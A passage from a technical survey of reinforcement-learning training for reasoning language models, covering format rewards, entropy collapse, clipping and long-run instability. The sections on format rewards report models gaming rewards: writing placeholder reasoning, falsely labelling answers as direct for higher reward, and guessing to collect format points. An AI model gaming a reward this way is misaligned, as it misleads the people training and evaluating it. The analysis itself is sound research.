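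With DAPO's reward of −1 for wrong answers, the same formula with a coefficient of 0 would raise the reward for a truncated wrong answer to 0. A model would then score better by running to the length limit than by finishing with a wrong answer. NVIDIA's code also cannot apply this penalty and DAPO's gradual length penalty in the same run.

Ring-Zero's rule is stricter than NVIDIA's formula in that it allows no text after the closing answer tag. A model that repeats its answer five times and then stops fails Ring-Zero's rule but receives no penalty under NVIDIA's formula.

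NVIDIA refers readers to *DLER* for an explanation of the penalty. Liu and colleagues found in that paper that, with the rest of their recipe in place, more elaborate length penalties, such as a cosine curve, gave no better trade-off between accuracy and length than scoring truncated answers as zero.

### Placeholder reasoning and empty thinking sections

In some other projects, the model did gain reward while defeating the purpose of the format. Under the early rules in *Logic-RL*, the model sometimes skipped the thinking section, put its reasoning inside the answer tags, restated the question instead of reasoning, or wrote phrases such as "thinking process here". The system prompt shows the thinking tags around the words "reasoning process here", so the model may have been copying the template. Such a copy earns the full format reward if the rule checks only for tags.

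Xie and colleagues also list cases where the model gave a correct answer in a layout their program could not read. Such answers lose reward, so they are failures to learn the format, not exploits of it.

The team tightened the rules until each tag had to appear exactly once and in the right order, with genuine reasoning inside and a readable conclusion. They call the result "nearly unhackable". That is plausible for the tags, which a program can check, but pattern matching cannot establish whether the reasoning is genuine. The reward for correct answers probably did more to discourage placeholder reasoning, because the puzzles are hard to solve without working through them.

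*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes the opposite exploit in AutoThink, a model that can either reason at length or answer directly. Correct direct answers earned a higher reward than correct answers with a thinking section, and the first token determined which kind an answer counted as. The model could therefore earn a higher reward for the same work by falsely marking an answer as direct. In one example, it did this and then reasoned anyway, with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", before producing the closing thinking tag a second time. On AIME 2024, the answers it marked as direct used a very large number of tokens.

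A format reward can also make guessing safer than gathering evidence. *FrameThinker* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about long videos by choosing which frames to inspect. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model learned to answer immediately, even at random, because a guess reliably earned the format reward while a malformed request for frames could earn nothing. The team removed the format reward. Malformed requests still failed without it because they ended the attempt.

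Very small models can learn to write too little or too much. In *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025), a model with half a billion parameters trained on school word problems with several separate rewards, including one for giving an integer. In one setup, its responses became drastically shorter while the integer reward spiked, which suggests that it was exploiting that reward by writing little besides digits. With a reward based on length, its responses reached the maximum length early in training. This was a training failure rather than an exploit, because none of the rewards rose.

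### When a format rule holds back a base model

Zeng and colleagues tested a rule that penalized a missing box more than a wrong answer. It gave −1 to any answer without a box, even a correct one. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct but unboxed, 4 are wrong but boxed, and 8 are wrong and unboxed. The boxed wrong answers then get an advantage of +1.73, and the correct ones get −0.58. If the verifier ignored the format and could still read the unboxed answers, the correct answers would get +1.73 and the boxed wrong ones −0.58.

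Under this rule, Llama-3.1-8B, which struggled with the format, produced rapidly longer answers without becoming more accurate, and its training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became shorter than without the rule. The example above explains the Llama result better than the Qwen one, because a model that already uses the box loses few correct answers to the rule. Zeng and colleagues attribute both results to reduced exploration.

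*Logic-RL* shows that a strict format does not always have this effect. Answers from its Qwen2.5-7B model grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 over the first 1,000 steps, and the model's average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89% by the end of training. Xie and colleagues recommend ending the prompt with the opening thinking tag, which makes the format easier for the model to follow.

The two teams also weighted format differently. In *Logic-RL*, getting a well-formatted answer right added 3.5 points and fixing the format of a wrong answer added 2.5, while in the SimpleRL-Zoo test each added 1. Even so, Xie and colleagues struggled with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which kept writing Python code blocks that broke the required format.

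Hu and colleagues gave no separate format reward in Open-Reasoner-Zero. Their verifier read the result from between the answer tags, so a correct result outside the tags scored 0, the same as a wrong one, and tags alone added nothing to the score. The prompt described the format and supplied the opening thinking tag. The base model often followed the format even before this training, and training with the correctness reward quickly made it do so more consistently.

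*InftyThink+* (2026) makes a similar case against format rewards. Its method needs well-formed output from each round of reasoning to start the next, so a badly formatted attempt fails the task anyway. A separate format reward is therefore largely redundant and could encourage superficial template matching.

Hu and colleagues go too far in arguing that their minimal reward leaves "no room for potential reward hacking". The rule they describe places no condition on text after the closing answer tag, so it would reward the same garbled endings as Ring-Zero's loose rule.

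Models trained without a format reward can also fail to end their answers cleanly. In SimpleRL-Zoo, Zeng and colleagues rewarded Mistral-7B only for correctness, yet many of its answers hit the length limit and contained incoherent text in mixed languages. To detect this, they tracked the share of truncated answers and, separately, the average length of answers that ended normally. For most other models, less than 5% of answers hit the limit, while the finished ones grew longer. The average length of all answers would not have distinguished Mistral's incoherent text from the healthier growth in those models.

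Evidence from another kind of task also favours omitting the format reward. *MEM1* (2025) trained an agent to answer multi-part questions and tested a rule that ended a turn with a penalty of −1 if the tags were wrong. Training converged faster with the rule, but the share of exactly correct answers ended at 0.466, compared with 0.709 for a reward based only on the outcome.

### Format learning counted as better reasoning

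If a verifier cannot parse a model's answers, teaching the model the right format raises its score even if its reasoning stays the same. *Scaling Up RL* reports a 54.8% improvement on logic puzzles, by far its largest in any domain. The starting model had done poorly even on simple algebra and arithmetic, and the team found that it consistently put its answers in a box, although the prompt asked for answer tags. After training, the model scored highly on these easier tasks, and the team concluded that "formatting is relatively easy to learn".

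Part of the 54.8% therefore reflects a change of tags. The model still often made no progress on some of the harder categories, such as games and code, which the paper attributes to missing skills or background knowledge.

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a format reward alone can raise scores. The reward program checked only that the answer was a well-formed mathematical expression, not whether it was correct. For the first 15 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as fast as it did with a correctness reward, and the paper attributes about 85% of the total gain to this early phase. After that, the format-only model barely improved. The table gives average scores on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and 500 MATH problems. The last column shows the gain from the format reward divided by the gain from the correctness reward.

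| Starting model | Before training | Correctness reward | Format reward only | Format gain / correctness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 77% |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama 3.1) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B (a Mistral model) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 44% |

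Format-only training raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's score on the 500 MATH problems from 1.0% to 27.4%. Xin and colleagues see this as evidence that reinforcement learning mainly activates knowledge the model already has. But some of the gain may be explained by the prompt used to measure the starting score, which was a template designed for Qwen's models. Zeng and colleagues measured the same base model at 19.4% with their own prompt, so about 70% of the rise only brought the model up to what another evaluation had found before any training.

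A more direct test is to grade the same outputs twice, once strictly and once leniently. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained with GRPO on school word problems gained 13 points on MATH when answers had to be in the trained format, and 3 points with lenient grading.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) applied this idea to released models from the SimpleRL projects, using multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. It scored the outputs with answer-reading programs from public code, most of which look for a box first, and again with a program that also accepts answers stated in the text. The average gain from reinforcement learning was 22.5 points with the first method and 4.0 with the second. Over four pairs of base and trained models, 82% of the reported gain came from answer format, or 77% when other language models read the responses in place of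 the second program.

Among outputs with a readable answer, a box appeared in 26.6% of those from the base models and 58.3% of those from the trained models. SimpleRL-Zoo used no format reward, so a correctness reward alone can teach a format, as it did in Open-Reasoner-Zero. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, both base and trained models boxed nearly all their answers, and programs that read only the box showed almost no gain from format. The 82% figure therefore does not apply to the mathematics scores that most of the open projects report.

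The format share depends on the model and on the program that reads the answers. It was 56% with a program that also picks up letters in the text. It was only about 2% for the 32-billion-parameter DAPO model, because its base model already used the box when asked. Lyu generated new outputs with new prompts, so the study does not correct SimpleRL-Zoo's published scores. The method needs only stored outputs. If it were applied to NVIDIA's puzzles, with a program that accepts both boxes and answer tags, it could show how much of the 54.8% came from better reasoning.

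## How the policy loses its diversity: entropy collapse

Each round of reinforcement learning makes some tokens more likely and others less likely, so a model can settle on one way of answering a question before it has properly tried the alternatives. Once its rollouts are nearly the same, it learns almost nothing from comparing them. The DAPO, Skywork, NVIDIA and Ring-Zero teams all ran into this problem, which they call entropy collapse.

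### What entropy measures

If each possible next token $v$ has probability $p(v)$, the entropy, or randomness, of the model's choice is

$$
H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)
$$

The table gives three examples, using natural logarithms.

| Probabilities of three possible tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.04 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 |

Training logs usually show entropy as an average over all tokens in the sampled answers. This average is low even in a healthy model, because the preceding text makes most tokens close to certain. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on school word problems. The most likely token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps.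 Most of the entropy comes from the few positions where more than one token is reasonably likely.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was about 0.37 per token before reinforcement learning and 0.018 with GRPO at four updates per batch. Even at 0.018, the model does not repeat itself word for word. A 1,000-token answer then has a total entropy of 18, equivalent to a choice among tens of millions of equally likely texts, though many of them may differ only in wording.

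### How collapse sustains itself

When training makes the tokens of successful answers more likely, the model samples the alternatives less often. A method that the model uses in 1% of attempts is missing from about 85% of groups of 16, and those groups give no information about whether it works. If the method becomes rarer still, training may never provide that information.

As the answers to a question become more similar, they also tend to be all right or all wrong. Suppose two models are both correct half the time. The first solves every question in half of its attempts, so almost every group of 16 contains both right and wrong answers. The second always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, so the rewards within each group are identical and training stops with half of the questions still unsolved.

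### DAPO's explanation: clipping holds back rare tokens

*DAPO* traces the collapse partly to GRPO's upper clipping bound. The bound usually limits the rise in a token's probability to 20% of its current value, which leaves a rare token little room to grow but has no effect on a very common one, since its probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

| Probability when sampled | Bound with a range of 0.2 | Bound with a range of 0.28 |
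|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.128 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 (no limit) | 1.15 (no limit) |

The team's remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper clipping range to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. Widening the lower range too would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens toward zero.

The extra room is small in a single batch but compounds over many. If a token were in successful answers in every batch and always reached the bound, its probability would take 22 rollout steps to climb from 0.01 to 0.5 with a range of 0.2, and 16 with a range of 0.28. The bound is also looser than it appears in the table. It removes the incentive to raise a token's probability further but does not undo a rise that has already overshot, and it cannot affect the first update on a fresh batch.

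In the DAPO team's runs, the tokens that hit the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2. This is partly automatic, because a probability that starts above 0.83 cannot grow by 20%. The stronger evidence is that entropy recovered after the team raised the bound. The team also found that a slow rise in entropy correlated with better performance.

### Dynamic sampling restores the signal but not the diversity

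DAPO also uses dynamic sampling, which replaces groups of answers that all received the same reward. The team introduced it because the share of questions whose sampled answers were all correct kept growing during training. As that share grows, fewer questions contribute to each update, which makes the updates noisier.

The discarded groups had zero advantages, so removing them does not make any rare token more likely. Dynamic sampling only finds the questions on which the model's answers still differ in correctness, and it requires more sampling as those questions run out. Filling a batch of 512 takes about 1,024 questions if half of the groups are all correct or all wrong, and about 2,560 if four-fifths are. *DAPO* reports that training still took no longer overall, because a few very long answers account for most of the sampling time and the model needed fewer steps.

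Another reason He and colleagues filter out uniform groups is that a KL penalty or an entropy bonus still acts on them, so leaving them in gives these terms more weight relative to the reward.

Uniform groups can occur without collapse. Before any reinforcement learning, He and colleagues ran the distilled 7-billion-parameter model 16 times on each math problem. It failed every time on 21.4% of the problems and succeeded every time on 32.4%, so more than half would have given no signal from the start.

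### What speeds up collapse

The Skywork experiments tested several suspected causes on this distilled model. The baseline run used 64 questions per batch, 16 answers per question and one update, with no entropy bonus. Its entropy fell gradually, and after 2,700 steps it scored 69.2% on AIME 2024.

| Change to the baseline | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|
| 16 or 32 questions per batch | little difference |
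| 4 or 8 answers per question | little difference |
| 2 or 4 updates, by splitting the batch | rapid collapse |
| 2 or 4 updates, by reusing the whole batch | rapid collapse |
| 4 updates on a batch of 256 questions | collapse at least as rapid |

Splitting a batch into several updates means that each update uses fewer questions and that the later updates use answers an older version of the model wrote (off-policy data). To separate the two effects, the team also ran single-update training with batches of 16 and 32 questions. Entropy did not collapse in these runs, and they eventually overtook the multi-update runs with the same number of questions per update. He and colleagues therefore blame the off-policy data.

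The multi-update runs also updated the model more often per rollout step, which would speed up any trend. The extra updates are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because entropy in these runs became very small within a few steps, while the baseline trained for thousands of steps.

In these experiments, extra updates per batch led to worse test scores, although they added little time. Sampling took 78% of the time in the baseline run, and 1,000 rollout steps took 116 hours with one update per batch and 118 hours with four.

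### Sampling temperature and NVIDIA's comparison of four settings

Raising the sampling temperature, a number that divides the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities, is a simple way to get more varied answers. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, the probabilities become 0.86 and 0.14 at 1.2, and 0.975 and 0.025 at 0.6.

*Scaling Up RL* reports that a higher temperature only delays collapse, because entropy starts higher but keeps falling. This is plausible, since training can cancel a temperature of 1.2 by widening the gaps between the raw scores by 20%. *SCOPE-RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports that entropy fell steadily under plain GRPO at every temperature tested.

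A low sampling temperature can still harm training. In NVIDIA's first run, training at 0.6 soon became unstable, and both the reward and the AIME 2024 score dropped. At 1.2, the reward started lower but rose steadily and overtook the reward at 0.6. The higher temperature also worked better in the seventh run, when the model was already strong. He et al. found that a 32-billion-parameter model trained at 0.6 either started with very low entropy or lost nearly all of its entropy within about 100 steps.

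NVIDIA then compared four settings on its distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model:

- plain GRPO, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus
- GRPO with a small KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.0001)
- DAPO's wider upper clipping range
- an adaptive entropy bonus, which switches on when entropy falls below a target.

Under plain GRPO, entropy dropped sharply early on and stayed low. The other three configurations reduced the problem to varying degrees. The team found the adaptive bonus the most flexible, but it requires a well-chosen target and adds another sensitive hyperparameter. The final recipe combined the KL penalty with a wider clipping range, although other teams dispute whether a KL penalty helps in long runs.

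In a separate test of clipping ranges, an upper range of 0.4 gave the best validation scores. Narrowing the lower range from 0.2 to 0.1 raised entropy but worsened the results, so preserving entropy was not enough to improve learning.

### Which tokens reduce entropy

By 2026, researchers had blamed entropy collapse on tokens with positive advantages, tokens the model has already mastered, off-policy updates and narrow training data. These explanations are easier to reconcile with an example of how a single token affects entropy. Suppose the model must choose between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so entropy is 0.33. If an update rewards the common token and raises its probability to 0.92, entropy falls to 0.28. If the update instead rewards the rare token and raises its probability to 0.12, entropy rises to 0.37. Penalizing either token has the opposite effect.

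| Token | In a correct answer | In a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Common | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Rare | entropy rises | entropy falls |

For an idealized update without clipping, the formula that Park and colleagues derive reduces to

$$
\Delta H\propto-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\hat{A},\,\log\pi_\theta\big)
$$

Entropy falls when the tokens with high advantages are ones the model already considers likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B met this condition before reinforcement learning began. Jin and colleagues found that it generally gave correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones.

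Jin and colleagues argue that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. Most sampled tokens are ones the policy already considers likely, so rewarding them concentrates probability further, while penalizing them spreads it out. Entropy ended at 0.015 when the team trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and at 0.88 when it trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages.

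*SCOPE-RL* shows that the sign of the advantage only partly explains changes in entropy. Wang and colleagues added 64 extra answers to each batch of 4,096, sampled at a higher or lower temperature. Correct answers sampled at a high temperature raised entropy, and wrong ones lowered it. At a low temperature, both effects reversed. This fits the table above, because a high temperature produces more rare tokens. Low-temperature wrong answers are still a poor remedy for entropy collapse, because the reward collapsed when the team used them.

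According to Jin and colleagues' summary, Cui and colleagues (2025) attribute entropy collapse to tokens that are both likely and rewarded, which are roughly the ones the model has already mastered. Their two remedies restrict updates on those tokens. In Jin and colleagues' tests, these remedies kept entropy at about 0.2, compared with 0.018 for GRPO. Ignoring a small random selection of positive-advantage tokens raised entropy only to 0.058. This suggests that choosing the right tokens matters, although the methods may not have affected the same number of tokens.

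### What clipping, off-policy updates and narrow data add

To isolate the effect of clipping, Park and colleagues trained models with random rewards, which contain nothing to learn. Entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models with the usual clipping range of 0.2 on both sides. The upper bound lowers entropy by limiting how much rare tokens in rewarded answers can gain probability, while the lower bound raises it by limiting how much rare tokens in penalized answers can lose.

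The team also copied a model after its first update on a batch and gave each copy a different clipping rule for the second update. Clipping at the upper bound lowered entropy by nearly three times as much as clipping at the lower bound raised it. This part of the collapse is an artifact of the training objective, since it occurs even when the reward favours no particular output.

Entropy collapse also has causes other than clipping. With real rewards, entropy fell in a 3-billion-parameter model even after Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping bound, although the same setting had raised entropy when rewards were random. They attribute the fall to training suppressing incorrect reasoning. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, entropy still fell from 0.37 to 0.12 under GRPO with a single update per batch, where clipping has almost no effect.

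Off-policy updates seem to amplify the effect of clipping. Jin and colleagues found that more updates per batch made entropy fall faster under the default clipping range, as in the Skywork experiments. With an upper range of 0.28, more updates made entropy rise faster, so training on old data does not always push a model toward collapse.

Training on narrow data also contributes to entropy collapse. Jin and colleagues trained on subsets of DAPO's 17,000 problems and found that smaller subsets generally led to lower entropy. At all but one size, a subset of similar problems also led to lower entropy than a random subset. Yet a model trained on only 616 similar problems performed about as well as one trained on the full set, despite its loss of entropy.

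### The fastest algorithms were the least stable

Tang and colleagues compared four algorithms on Ring-Zero's 104-billion-parameter base model, with the same data and learning rate. Besides GRPO and DAPO, they tested GSPO, which clips whole answers, and CISPO, which limits a token's weight without dropping the token. If a token in a correct answer has become six times as likely, it contributes nothing in GRPO but still counts in CISPO, with Ring-Zero's maximum weight of 5.

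CISPO learned fastest but was also the most prone to entropy collapse and instability, followed on both counts by DAPO and then GRPO. GSPO, by contrast, kept entropy high, but its answers grew only slightly longer, so Tang and colleagues consider it unsuitable for teaching a base model to reason.

This ranking is surprising because both DAPO and CISPO let rare tokens gain more probability, which should preserve entropy. Tang and colleagues argue that strengthening rare tokens also magnifies small numerical differences between the program that samples answers and the one that trains the model. If so, entropy collapsed as part of a wider breakdown rather than through the gradual narrowing that Clip-Higher addresses. A wider clipping range can reduce the narrowing while making the breakdown more likely.

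The methods do not consistently rank in the same order on smaller models. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CISPO averaged 53.2 on seven mathematics benchmarks, DAPO 51.9 and GRPO 51.6. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, DAPO came first with 48.6, followed by CISPO with 47.9 and GRPO with 47.7.

### When entropy rises into gibberish

Entropy can also rise too high, and attempts to prevent collapse can cause this. A model that gives too much probability to unlikely tokens starts to ramble, and *DAPO* associates very high entropy with gibberish and repetition.

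The most direct such attempt is an entropy bonus, which adds a multiple of the entropy to the objective. He et al. tried five fixed coefficients on their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model after its first training stage. At 0.0001, entropy still fell toward zero. At 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, entropy eventually shot up and the model broke down, which happened sooner with larger coefficients. The right coefficient also depends on the data. At 0.001, entropy steadily fell on one set of math problems and rose on another.

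He and colleagues suspect that the entropy bonus raises the probability of many unintended tokens, because it covers the whole vocabulary. A calculation supports this. Suppose a model is certain of the next token, and 1% of the probability then moves elsewhere. Entropy rises to 0.06 if all of that 1% goes to one sensible alternative, but to 0.17 if it is spread evenly over 100,000 other tokens. The bonus therefore rewards spreading probability over nonsense tokens more than giving it to one sensible alternative. A 1% chance of nonsense at every token puts about ten stray tokens into a 1,000-token answer.

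Their adaptive version turns the bonus off whenever entropy is above a target of 0.2. The coefficient starts at 0, rises by 0.005 after each step below the target and falls by the same amount after each step above it. A coefficient fixed at 0.005 led to a breakdown, so much of the adaptive version's benefit probably comes from turning the bonus off. In a run with four updates per batch, adaptive control prevented collapse and improved test scores. But entropy remained unstable, and the team recommends the method only for one or two updates per batch.

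The clipping range can also be too wide. In the same four-update setup, upper ranges of 0.25 and 0.265 prevented collapse and improved test scores, but DAPO's value of 0.28 made entropy rise sharply, with no improvement. NVIDIA's value of 0.4 worked on a smaller distilled model, perhaps helped by the KL penalty, so the right value may depend on the project.

Wang and colleagues measured the cost of pushing these remedies too far on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

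| Training method | Average over seven mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.6 |
| Entropy bonus, coefficient 0.01 | 51.7 |
| Entropy bonus, coefficient 0.03 | 51.1 |
| Entropy bonus, coefficient 0.05 | 47.2 |
| Upper clipping range 0.4 | 47.3 |
| Upper clipping range 0.5 | 46.7 |

Their own method, SCOPE-RL, averaged 54.8. It adds a few correct answers to the training batch, sampling them at a higher temperature when entropy is below a target and at a lower temperature when entropy is above it. When the team varied the target, performance peaked at intermediate entropy.

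### How much of the loss is ordinary learning

A model that has learned to solve a problem should be more certain of each step, so some loss of entropy is a normal result of training. The covariance formula also implies this, because entropy falls whenever training reinforces correct steps that the model already favoured.

However, accuracy can improve without such a loss. Jin and colleagues used an adaptive bonus to keep Qwen2.5-Math-7B close to its original entropy, and its AIME 2024 score still rose, ending higher than with plain GRPO. The table compares this run with others from the same study, using scores averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

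| Training | Entropy | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Four updates, upper range 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Four updates, entropy held near its original level | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Four updates, no negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
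| Four updates, no positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Entropy is a poor predictor of average accuracy in these runs. The second run has a thirtieth of the entropy of the third and scores a point higher. On programming problems, which were not part of the training, lower entropy went with higher accuracy. In the Skywork experiments, however, faster entropy collapse generally came with worse test scores. Skywork trained a distilled model for longer, so the loss of exploration may have had more time to hurt performance.

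The harm from low entropy is clearer when a model gets many attempts. In the table, the two runs with the lowest entropy solved the fewest problems at least once. Park and colleagues found a similar difference in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they trained three times with each setting. Removing the upper clipping bound raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average accuracy hardly changed, at 38.0% and 38.2%. The loss can therefore go unnoticed when a benchmark reports only average accuracy.

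The model's confidence in its wrong answers helps distinguish learning from a harmful loss of diversity. If entropy fell only because the model had learned more, its confidence would grow mainly in correct answers. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO also raised the probability of wrong answers, and that the gap between right and wrong answers narrowed. Both changes were larger when they sped up the collapse with a negative entropy bonus, and smaller when they used a positive one.

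## Breakdowns in runs of thousands of steps

A model can slowly lose diversity while its average scores stay steady. Several long runs also broke down more visibly, with scores or rewards falling sharply after hundreds or thousands of good steps. NVIDIA's prolonged training is well documented because the team stopped and changed it several times.

### NVIDIA's eight runs

NVIDIA trained its distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight successive runs. The team tracked scores on a validation set covering mathematics, programming, science, instruction-following and a graph puzzle, and intervened when they fell or stopped improving. The table follows the account in *Scaling Up RL*.

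| Run | What the team changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Started with mathematics, programming, science and puzzles | Scores rose, then training became unstable and scores fell |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Added instruction-following tasks | Answers suddenly lengthened, mainly because the model failed to stop |
| 4 and 5 | Penalized answers that did not end properly | Answers shortened a little, and gains levelled off |
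| 6 and 7 | Sampled 32 answers per question instead of 16, with two hard resets | Scores and answer length rose |
| 8 | Raised the length limit from 8K to 16K and went back to 16 answers | Small gains in hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

A hard reset replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the trained model. It also clears the optimizer's record of past gradients.

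The best evidence for resets comes from the first two runs. When the team extended Run 1 without a reset, its score on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces dropped sharply. Run 2 kept the same settings after a reset and continued to improve. The resets in Runs 6 and 7 are harder to judge because the team doubled the number of answers per question at the same time. The paper reports no test of resetting only the reference or only the optimizer, so either could have caused the recovery in Run 2.

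### What a reset changes

NVIDIA's explanation is that as the model moves away from a fixed reference, the KL penalty may come to dominate the loss and hold back further learning. It isn't obvious that the penalty could grow this large, because its coefficient $\beta$ was only 0.0001. If $x=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for a sampled token, the penalty pushes the token's log-probability up with a strength of $\beta(x-1)$, while the reward pushes it with a strength equal to the advantage. For a token that training has made ten times rarer than in the reference, the penalty's push is 0.0009. The token would have to be about 10,000 times rarer for the penalty to match an advantage of +1.

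The penalty could still affect training in two ways. It spikes when sampling occasionally picks an extremely rare token. It also always pushes the model back toward the reference, whereas the reward's updates from correct and wrong answers partly cancel. In some of NVIDIA's runs, progress did stall as the measured KL divergence suddenly rose. Copying the current model into the reference sets $x$ to 1 for every token, which removes the penalty until the model changes again.

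The optimizer, AdamW, divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. The average of squares changes slowly. Suppose gradients are 100 times their usual size for ten updates and then return to normal. With the common decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the optimizer's updates soon shrink to about a tenth of their normal size, and 1,000 updates later they are still only about a sixth. At NVIDIA's four updates per rollout step, learning would be slow for those 250 rollout steps. Resetting the optimizer would avoid this. Many training programs cap the size of gradients, which would weaken the effect.

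Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, make a mathematical case for resetting the reference. With a reward $r$ and a KL penalty of strength $1/\eta$, the best policy is

$$
\pi^\star(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta\, r(y)}
$$

Suppose $\eta=1$ and a model answers a question correctly once in six attempts, so its odds of being correct are 1 to 5. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, training against a fixed reference can multiply those odds by at most $e$, or about 2.72, which limits accuracy to 35%. If the trained policy becomes the new reference after each round, the odds grow by the same factor every round, and accuracy reaches 97% after five rounds.

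A weaker penalty would also allow more progress, but Huang and colleagues prove that it can fail through what they call coverage collapse. In their example, the base model gives the best answer at least once in six attempts. Plain policy-gradient training nearly eliminates that answer while the average reward keeps rising, and recovering the answer takes exponentially many steps.

On a single question, this can happen only if the reward has intermediate values. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a rising average reward means correct answers are becoming more likely. NVIDIA's programming tasks gave partial credit for the fraction of tests a program passed. The model may therefore have earned more partial credit while writing fewer fully correct programs. That would fit the drop on Codeforces, but it is speculation.

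The theory supports NVIDIA's resets only loosely. Its guarantees apply to simplified models and a strong penalty, with $\eta$ around 1 for rewards between 0 and 1. NVIDIA's coefficient corresponds to an $\eta$ of roughly 10,000. At that value, even a fixed reference would hardly limit final accuracy.

Resets also helped in training against a neural network that imitates human preferences, where *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that they worked better than keeping the original reference and gradually weakening the penalty. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the model where the reward network is accurate, which matters much less when a program checks the answers.

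### The plateau near 3,000 steps

The training time also rules out the "hundreds of thousands of steps" in *Scaling Up RL*. About 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs is 500 hours, which would allow only 18 seconds per step even for 100,000 steps. In *BroRL*, NVIDIA's follow-up, somewhat larger steps of the same method took about 15 minutes each on twice as many GPUs.

*BroRL* reports 3,000 steps, which would rise only to about 12,000 if every gradient update were counted separately. Hu and colleagues, who announced the resulting model as ProRL v2, give the number of steps as "3,000+".

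To test whether this model had really stopped improving, *BroRL* continued training it with the original 16 answers per question and, separately, with 512.

| Continued training | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 225 steps, 16 answers per question | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 535 steps, 16 answers per question | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
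| 134 steps, 512 answers per question | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 191 steps, 512 answers per question | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

Continuing to train with 16 answers per question raised the average math score by only 0.33 points in 134 hours, whereas training with 512 answers per question raised it by 1.16 points in 123 hours. The programming score kept rising slowly with 16 answers, so the plateau was only partial.

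Rare methods are more likely to appear in a large group. A method that the model uses in 1% of attempts is absent from most groups of 16 but only 0.6% of groups of 512. The paper makes a similar theoretical argument. Rewarding sampled correct tokens and penalizing sampled wrong ones always adds probability to correct tokens. But because probabilities must add up to 1, the update also shifts the probabilities of tokens that weren't sampled, which can help or hurt. This side effect shrinks as the program samples more answers.

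The experiment increased the batch size along with the number of answers per question, so it does not isolate the effect of either. Each step with 512 answers per question trained on about 65,000 answers in total, compared with about 8,000 in the original method, and the team raised the learning rate to match. Sampling was also twice as fast and fewer groups had uniform rewards, so the run with 512 answers per question trained on roughly twice as many useful answers in a similar time. A run with 16 answers to each of 4,096 questions would have the same batch size and could separate the two effects.

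The plateau may also be specific to NVIDIA's recipe. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained the same distilled model for 4,380 steps with fixed settings. The run used GRPO with DAPO's wider clipping range, but no KL penalty, resets or dynamic sampling. The reward rose throughout, and entropy showed no lasting drift. The model averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.1% for ProRL v2, and *JustRL* estimates that it used half as much compute. With DAPO's gradual length penalty added, the AIME 2024 score levelled off at 50% instead of 55%.

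These results show that training can run for thousands of steps without resets, but they do not contradict NVIDIA's account of Run 1. He et al. trained and tested only on mathematics, while the sharp drop in NVIDIA's extended run was in programming. They also used half NVIDIA's learning rate. They say they cannot tell which parts of their setup kept training stable.

### How small numerical differences grow

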